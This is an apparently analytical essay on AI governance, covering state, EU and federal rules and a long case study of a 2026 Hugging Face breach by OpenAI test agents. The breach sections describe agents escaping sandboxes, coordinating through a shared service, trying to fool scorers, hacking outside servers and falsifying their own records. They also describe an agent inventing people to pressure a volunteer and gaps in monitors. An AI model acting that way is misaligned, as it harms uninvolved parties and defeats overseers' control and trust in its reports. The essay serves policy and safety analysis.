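Tam explains that Illinois's law, SB 315, will require developers to get an independent audit of their compliance every year, starting in 2028. California and New York have no such requirement. Tam also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

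State AI laws so far mostly add to one another, though companies often object that a patchwork of them is hard to follow. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadlines in both California and New York, and it can use much of the same framework in both. The laws would conflict if one state required something that another forbade. Even without a conflict, differing definitions cost money because lawyers have to check each incident against each statute.

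The EU's duty to report also depends on how the law defines an incident. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

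If thieves copied a model's weights from a developer's server, the developer could argue that it had no serious incident to report because nobody had yet suffered any of the four harms. It could add that the definition concerns AI systems, such as a chatbot, while the thieves took only the model inside one. If a terrorist later used the copy to kill people, the duty to report would clearly apply, but by then the AI Office would have lost its chance to help prevent the attack. The act also exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer might argue that it need not report an unreleased model's escape from a test.

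Official guidance has only partly closed this gap. In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance that covers high-risk AI systems but leaves out the separate duty for models with systemic risk. The Commission later published a reporting template for those models and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights. But developers can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

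Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* argues that precise legal definitions treat unsettled scientific categories as fixed and make the rules rigid. The stolen weights illustrate the problem. With a vague definition, though, a company can't be sure what to report and may choose the reading that suits it. A better remedy is a definition that includes near misses and that a regulator can update without a new statute. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions doesn't allow such updates, because it only produces recommendations to the legislature.

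### Who checks the companies' claims

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside evaluators but doesn't require it to hire any. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 should make outside checks easier to get. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with enough expertise to assess an AI model for safety risks and recommend improvements. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law makes evaluation compulsory for frontier developers; *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory oversight as a new proposal.

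Newsom's order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the application rules for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to begin carrying out the auditor law. Both are long waits given the pace of AI development, since Anthropic and OpenAI released several generations of models in 2026 alone.

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force set the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. That is almost a year before California's auditor scheme has to start, but a company that misses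 the deadline breaks no law. Because these rules are voluntary, they can be introduced quickly, but companies can also abandon them easily.

Auditors need to be able to report unfavourable findings, whoever requires the audits. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remark and a proposal for state officials to assign auditors to companies, with the power to revoke the auditors' licences. This would remove the temptation to please the companies that choose them, which helped to make credit ratings unreliable before 2008.

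A shortage of experts makes independence harder to achieve. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has gone to work for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. The last move helps build the state's expertise, while the other two show that companies compete for the same experts. A state that hires from this small pool will find it hard to avoid people with ties to the industry, though these moves are not evidence that anyone's judgement was biased.

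Some people fear that companies or politicians would capture any dedicated AI agency. An article in War on the Rocks replies that governments already depend on companies' unverified claims, which is itself a form of capture, and that the task is to design an agency better protected than the current system. This is a good reply to people who oppose having any agency, but it doesn't show that a particular agency would stay independent. That depends on its budget, its staff and who appoints its leaders.

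### Models, uses or companies

Legislators also have to choose what a rule applies to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a long-running debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Supporters of regulating uses say it lets developers experiment without licences or detailed technical standards. Supporters of regulating models say it puts the burden on a few developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology.

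The Carnegie Endowment points out that rules on uses can be at least as onerous as rules on models. A hospital, a bank and a school might each need to assess the same model. Rules on uses also do little to prevent catastrophe, because a terrorist will ignore them and a model that escapes during a test may not have any users yet. Rules on models deal with these cases better, but they need a way to identify dangerous models, and compute thresholds cover less of the danger as training becomes more efficient.

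A third option is to regulate the company. The rules would apply to a developer based on a company-wide measure, such as its yearly spending on AI research, and could cover its security, management and internal use of AI as well as its products. Bank supervisors similarly examine the whole bank rather than approve each loan. This approach suits frontier AI because many of the dangers arise before a company releases anything. It also prevents a company that spends billions of dollars on research from avoiding the rules by dividing its work among several smaller models.

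Regulating companies has a drawback too. A small company with an unusually dangerous model might escape regulation, which matters more as training gets cheaper. Legislators can reduce this problem by combining the approaches. SB 53 does so to some extent, since it covers developers based on their models' training compute and sets how much they have to do based on their revenue. Research spending would be a better measure than revenue for covering a well-funded start-up before it has customers.

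### California's plan of November 2026

California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, with advice from four outside experts. When Newsom commissioned the work in September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that his order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The agency's plan would introduce verification for much of what SB 53 leaves to trust.

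| | SB 53 now | The plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Continuous, by evaluators the state licenses |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; mostly after injury or death | Most within 48 hours; any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on risk | Contractors and former employees too |
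| Shutdown | No state power to order one | Tested shutdown plans; emergency orders by the state |
| AI that does AI research | Described in the company's framework | Quarterly reports on computing use; power to impose a cap |

The shutdown power would work like an emergency public health order. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect at once, pending court review, and that the company could seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

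Companies would also need to prove they can comply. They would test whether a model might resist shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere, and whether outsiders could access the controls. Even a successful shutdown would stop only the copies that the developer or its cloud provider controls, not other people's copies of an open-weight model.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considers the limit on recursive self-improvement the most important part of California's plan. According to his *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the limit would let the state cap the share of a company's computing power that AI systems use for AI research. A cap on the share would restrain a company less as it bought more chips. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 this way, and 60,000 if it tripled its total. To prevent that growth,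 the state would have to lower the percentage or cap the amount of computing power instead. It would also need a definition of AI research that companies couldn't avoid by relabelling their work.

No part of the plan is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the plan. But according to Wiblin, Becerra left out the cap on recursive self-improvement when he listed the parts he supported.

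A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might begin as early as the summer of 2027, which would make that date too late. His forecast is uncertain, but slow rule-making is a problem on less alarming forecasts too. Legislators have two ways to act faster:

- An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so they could pass one alone if few of them objected.
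- A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. The governor has to call the session.

Companies may also challenge the law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules violate free speech, regulate conduct outside California or deny them due process. The free speech argument has some force against disclosure duties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. The other two arguments look weaker. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. Courts have also long allowed emergency action before a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy rotten poultry before the owner had a hearing. A frontier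 model is worth far more, however, and officials may find it harder to show that it is dangerous.

The pork case is also relevant to the fear that AI companies will leave the state. Wiblin argues that they can't move all their researchers within months, and that California can apply its rules, within limits, to any company that does business there. His argument is fairly convincing for companies that want Californian customers, but less so for a developer abroad that publishes an open-weight model, because the state would have little power over that developer. A company could also move its riskiest research elsewhere over several years and sell only the finished product in California.

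### Three federal bills

A federal law would reach companies in every state and spare them a patchwork of state laws. Congress had plenty of drafts in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft out at the same time.

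By early December there were three serious proposals, according to Hashim and colleagues: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much the government would decide for itself:

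- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent verification organisations would evaluate models, and there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would also rely on such organisations, but developers would need a licence before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would set binding standards and leave the testing to the government's own evaluators. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research.

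The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce competitive haste, because officials could impose a common limit like the one Gan models on every American developer. It would also require the most government expertise. Most of its measures would have an 18-month wait, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. FRONTIER would need fewer government experts but would depend more on evaluators, who are also scarce.

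None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a remarkable political shift. Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, also opposes broad federal pre-emption. In Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the states laboratories for new laws. His campaign shows how hard it is to keep industry money out of regulation. Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation and gets much of its funding from Anthropic, supported it with more than $3 million. Wiener says the group backed him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation. His record fits that explanation, since he proposed SB 1047 long before the campaign, but Anthropic still gains influence if the legislators it helps to elect write the rules for its competitors.

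Congress has passed none of these bills, and they will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support them. Trump has called fears of catastrophic AI risk a "hoax" and might veto a strong law. To override a veto, a united Democratic Party would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

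## Systems that act and the case of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although no person had told them to. California's plan would require companies to report this kind of loss of control even when no one is injured. OpenAI and the evaluator METR both published detailed reports on the breach on 26 August 2026, which make it possible to test how well public health frameworks fit a hazard that acts on its own.

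### What the agents did

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computers. In each task, an agent had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But the sandboxes all got software from the same internal service.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach. The agents communicated by leaving messages in the shared software service, where METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000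 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret texts without solving the tasks. They kept going because they assumed a scoring program would read the record of their work and reject any cheating. Over the next few days they tried to learn how the scorer worked or to fool it, and some looked for clues in Hugging Face's private data. They got into dozens of the company's servers, using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer.

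OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The main events come from the technical report by OpenAI:

| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered |
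| 27 June | Scanned the internal research network | A tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the software service until it failed | Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the message board |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | Nothing; tests had resumed the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing; Hugging Face shut the agents out |
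| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests, and they made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The sandbox failed because agents found unknown flaws in the shared service. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It did not run its monitors, which are AI systems that read an agent's written reasoning and raise an alarm, on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI has improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

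METR's investigation supports the account of the agents but did not examine the safeguards. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the report notes every redaction that affected its conclusions.

### Incidents at Anthropic and a British institute

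The break-ins at three organisations that Anthropic found in its own tests came from just six runs out of 141,006. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

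- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this and continued.
- Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased newer model stopped.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

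The rates of misbehaviour, about 8 per cent at AISI and one in 23,500 at Anthropic, can't be compared directly because every agent at AISI had internet access and most of Anthropic's probably did not. Neither figure shows how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use.

### Where the analogy with public health breaks

Unlike energy, the hazard Haddon considered, OpenAI's agents looked for gaps in the barriers meant to contain them. When staff rebuilt the software service in July, they closed one route to the internet and wiped the message board, but agents soon found another route and built a new board.

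Some older hazards also respond to control measures. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and cigarette makers got round the ban on the word "light". But resistance spreads over many generations, as the drug kills susceptible bacteria and the others multiply, without any single bacterium searching for a way past the drug. OpenAI's training may have worked partly like this. Attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training rewarded some of them. The July agents also pursued a goal within a single episode, trying one route after another over a few days. Human hackers do this too, so computer security specialists already plan for it. Public health researchers have less experience with a product that does it against its maker's wishes.

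This weakens the case for Haddon's passive measures. Unlike a road guardrail, which will probably still stop this year's cars, a sandbox that held last year's agents may not hold their successors. Developers therefore have to keep attacking their own barriers, and OpenAI now plans to use its models to do so continuously.

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and never accepted the risk. The analogy works better here, because pedestrians and people who breathe secondhand smoke haven't chosen their exposure either. AI agents differ mainly in how early and how widely they can reach outsiders. During an Anthropic test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company that the model had not targeted.

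Copies of one model can also fail together. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Epidemiologists distinguish between outbreaks with a common source, such as a contaminated well, and outbreaks that spread from person to person. The breach had features of both. Most of the agents shared the same trained parameters, and so probably the same tendencies, but they also influenced each other. One agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then resumed when another posted the word "GO". A shared flaw in the research model can't explain why agents running on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined too. Separating agents prevents the spread, but fixing a common flaw requires changes to the model.

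The comparison is weakest where AI forms part of its own safeguards, because a tumour can't alter the hospital's notes. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for its small team to read, so it analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and once failed to point out that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. Agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, though only in small, obvious trials.

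Health researchers know about compromised evidence because tobacco companies funded misleading research for decades. Their remedy was independent research, but independent researchers may now need AI to read the evidence. They could use a rival company's model, but that would help only if it didn't have the same faults. AISI's tests give some reason to worry that it might, since models from two companies misbehaved.

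A model can also help build its successor by writing training data or code. METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's research model had contributed to later models in this way. Public health has no close precedent for this risk, because viruses reproduce without designing their successors.

Finally, a large enough catastrophe might leave society unable to learn from it. Pandemic planners face a milder version of this problem, so they learn from exercises and smaller outbreaks. The breach could serve the same purpose for AI. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last. The suggestion that it may be the last looks too strong, given how many other incidents came to light that summer. But warnings help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI had already received three warnings.

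### A cohort study of agents

Epidemiologists can study AI agents without waiting for a disaster. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) treat agents like participants in a cohort study, which follows a group over time and records what its members do and what happens to them. In their analogy, an agent's underlying model corresponds to a person's genes, and the number of tasks it has completed corresponds to a person's age.

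Their safety study followed 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. It examined whether "curiosity", defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need, was associated with later "probing", such as looking outside the folder or trying something the system blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23 per cent of tasks and probing in 18 per cent. Agents that had been curious earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe (95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about 25 per cent of probing events (5 to 38), or about 160 of the 641 observed. Curiosity became rarer as agents completed more tasks, but probing did not.

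A second study followed 106 agents through 20 tasks and tested whether looking at the data first led to fewer mistakes. Agents that had checked more often in earlier tasks had somewhat lower odds of a wrong or missing answer in the next one, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) for each standard deviation of checking. If every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did, there might have been about 7 per cent fewer errors (0 to 14).

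These results may not show cause and effect. An agent might both open extra files and probe because it finds the task hard, in which case hiding the files would not help. Jiang and Colditz chose to observe because an agent told to be curious shows only that it is obedient. But they could have tested the preventive measure directly by removing the extra files for a random half of the agents, which is easy to do even though similar experiments on smokers are rarely possible. The agents also worked separately in an artificial setting, so we can learn little from the study about agents that recruit each other. Most of the probing was probably far milder than a break-in, since listing the contents of another folder counted.

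The second study does help to show how far copies fail together. About 30 per cent of answers were wrong or missing. If failures had been independent, one agent in a pair would have succeeded and the other failed in 2 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 42 per cent, of pairs. Among agents with the same model and task, the figure was only 19 per cent. This implies a correlation of roughly

1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55

With that correlation, *n* copies provide as much information about the overall failure rate as *n* / [1 + 0.55(*n* − 1)] independent agents. For 100 copies, that is fewer than two independent agents. Some of the correlation comes from tasks that every model found hard, so the calculation doesn't isolate the effect of shared parameters. But it shows why a developer shouldn't treat a thousand runs of one model on one test as a thousand independent results.

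### Laboratory accidents and infectious disease

The history of tobacco is useful for understanding why developers under commercial pressure might neglect safeguards, but it is a poor comparison for the breach itself. Cigarettes slowly harm the people who buy them, whereas in the breach an unreleased model harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

Infectious disease control is a better comparison because behaviour spread among the agents. OpenAI even responded much as one would to an outbreak, by locking away the research model, separating the agents and tracing which other organisations they had reached. The main weakness of the comparison is that the agents shared plans and discoveries and divided up the work, which viruses don't do.

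Laboratory biosafety is the closest analogy. Scientists keep dangerous organisms to study them, and an accident can hurt people outside the laboratory who never agreed to the work. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox that probably came from a laboratory below her workplace. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease infected English farms near the Pirbright research site, and investigators thought the most likely route was a leaking drain shared by a public institute and a vaccine company. OpenAI's software service was a similar weak point, a shared system that undermined the isolation of everything connected to it.

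Biosafety rules match containment to the danger of the organism, but an AI developer often runs a test to find out how dangerous its model is. Laboratories that receive an unknown virus usually begin with strict containment and relax it later. AI developers could do the same, although strict isolation makes some tests less realistic. They would also have to borrow from computer security, because a model, unlike a virus, can search for weaknesses in its containment.

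### Control and feedback

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for ways an organisation can lose control, whereas many other methods of risk analysis look for parts that can break. STPA describes a system as controllers that act on a process and receive feedback from it. A thermostat, for example, controls a boiler using readings from a thermometer. If somebody puts the thermometer in the wrong room, the rest of the house can freeze even though every part works.

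An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each action could be unsafe: because nobody takes it, because somebody takes it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Work out why a controller might make that mistake, such as missing feedback or a false belief about the process.

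Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied this in June to an imaginary frontier developer whose staff use an AI coding agent that can change the company's own software. They worry that people might be unable to check, reverse or stop those changes in time to prevent serious harm. One of the eight hazards they identify is a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual abilities, from which they derive the rule that safeguards must match or exceed those abilities at all times.

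They also used a related method to examine how developers' published frameworks and the law address control, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but often don't specify who is in charge, and they give nobody clear responsibility for pausing or restricting an agent or for reporting incidents. One named controller can expand an agent's use, but none is responsible for reducing it. With a third method, they showed how ordinary variations in daily work can gradually weaken safeguards.

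The Hugging Face breach shows why this approach is useful. On 27 June the alert worked and staff investigated it. They knew agents were using the software service as a message board, but still judged that the test could continue. In STPA's terms, the controller received feedback, misjudged the process and failed to take a necessary action. On 7 July OpenAI allowed tests to restart before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing, which in STPA's terms was an action taken at the wrong time. A Haddon matrix would list "stop the test" as a measure, but wouldn't show why nobody used it.

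OpenAI has since told responders that, after one of its most severe alerts, they should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Carlucci and colleagues had already questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough, given how fast agents act. During the five days METR studied most closely, the agents posted an average of about 300 messages and files every half-hour.

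A method is easy to fit to an accident that has already happened, so this is weak evidence that STPA would have prevented the breach. The study also relied on public documents, which may omit responsibilities that exist inside a company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would draw the system differently. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it can reveal a gap but not how much risk the gap adds.

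### Was it only bad configuration?

Sceptics think the incidents reveal more about careless testing than about AI. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Anthropic described its own three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, although AISI later added a third set of incidents. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, since Hugging Face revealed the attack before OpenAI did, and California is now suing OpenAI over it.

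The sceptics have good evidence. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, switched off filters, did not monitor their reasoning and let testing continue after warnings. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, giving the model the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and mainly aimed to fool the scorer.

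But bad configuration doesn't explain why so many agents took the opportunity. According to METR's later reading of the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it anyway. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. A few agents refused, so other responses were possible. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven attackers out of 700, if it applied equally to all of them. And developers will still need to switch off some safeguards when they measure what a model can do.

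Further experiments could separate the two explanations:

| Experiment | If configuration is to blame | If the models' tendencies are to blame | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give agents tasks they can solve | Attacks stop | Some continue | At AISI, some agents attacked even with the instructions needed to solve the task |
| State clearly what is off limits | Agents comply | Some still break the rules | OpenAI's agents had strict rules on how to solve the task and tried to get round them |
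| Show agents that a target is real | Agents stop | Some continue | Opus 4.7 continued; Anthropic's newest model stopped |
| Compare models before and after the suspect training | Little difference | More attacks after training | Probing increased during training, but OpenAI has published no such comparison |

The evidence favours a mixed explanation. Anthropic's incidents fit the sceptics' account fairly well, because its models had false information about where they were, but the Hugging Face breach fits it less well. Better isolation and monitoring are sensible first steps on either view. If the models' tendencies are part of the cause, developers also need to change how they train the models.

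The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. This could take weeks or months. For the Hugging Face breach, investigators would also need access to the research model, which METR could not query during its visit. OpenAI had put the model in encrypted storage, so the company could still let an outside team run the missing comparison.

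## Studies that compare the levels

No study has measured how much acting at each level reduces catastrophic risk, because there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Researchers have instead asked experts for their judgement and built mathematical models and simulations. Simple arithmetic is enough to show which facts the comparison depends on.

### Five developers

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is then

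1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9 per cent

If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 4.4 per cent, and if it removes its risk completely, the total falls to 3.9 per cent. If a law or other measure cuts every developer's risk by 30 per cent, the total falls further, to 3.5 per cent. Here a modest measure that covers every developer reduces the total more than an excellent one at a single company, which is the reasoning behind Rose's population strategy.

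The ranking can change with the assumptions. In the last row of this table, the riskiest developer is the one that improves.

| Assumption | No measure | One developer halves its risk | Everyone's risk falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent risks | 4.9% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a cause they all share | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared cause | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
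| One developer has a 4% risk, the others 0.25% each | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

A shared cause might be a flawed training method that every company has copied. When the method fails, all five developers cause a catastrophe in the same year. Years with a catastrophe are then rarer than if the developers failed independently, but five disasters at once are much harder to survive than one. One company's precautions also achieve less, because the other four still cause catastrophes when the method fails.

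If one developer accounts for more than about 60 per cent of the total risk, it makes sense to concentrate on that developer, because halving its risk lowers the total more than the common measure would. But a regulator has to know which developer it is, because halving the risk of one of the four careful companies would lower the total only from 5.0 to 4.8 per cent.

Customers may also switch developers. Suppose one developer halves its risk by refusing more requests, and some of its customers go to a careless rival. If the extra business raises the rival's risk from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the improvement disappears. At 1.8 per cent, the total risk is 5.2 per cent, which is higher than if nobody had acted. A measure that binds all five developers gives customers no reason to switch among them, though some may go to a developer abroad.

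Nobody has measured any of these inputs. They are all invented, including the 30 per cent. A law would have to cut every developer's risk by about 10 per cent to match one developer halving its own, and there is no evidence on whether SB 53 does that.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks received between 34 and 163 sets of ratings.

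For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

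| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts expected sensible measures to cut each of these four risks by roughly 40 to 60 per cent, with the largest relative fall for competition. They still gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe after mitigation.

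The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The affected public mostly had medians of 2 or 3, although the experts considered it among the most vulnerable groups. Providers of computing infrastructure had comparatively low ratings.

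The category in that last rating included companies that supply data, and "responsibility" combined a duty to act, an ability to act and a part in causing the harm. A chip maker might have little duty but a great deal of ability, so the rating doesn't show that experts opposed acting on compute. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action by developers needs enforceable rules behind it. This argument from the researchers is reasonable, but they did not ask the surveyed experts which measures would work.

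An earlier survey did. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures, mostly things a developer would do or submit to. Three stood out:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information;
- audits by third parties before a model's release;
- risk assessments before release.

More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed that each of these was effective in every area of risk the survey covered, and more than 40 per cent included each in their preferred combination. SB 53 requires the first and last in some form but leaves the audits optional. Since the list contained few measures on chips or liability, the survey can't show that experts prefer developer-level measures to measures of those kinds.

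Expert opinion is weak evidence of what a measure would achieve, because no expert has seen a measure prevent an AI catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so one expert may have imagined a strict licensing law and another a few voluntary audits. The panel may also worry more than other experts do, because some members nominated themselves and everyone rated risks in their own specialty. Discussion between rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but it can't show whether a measure works.

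The estimates are also hard to combine. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated. They add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent is best read as a sign that informed people expect mitigation to help but not to be enough.

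### Who should give up compute for safety

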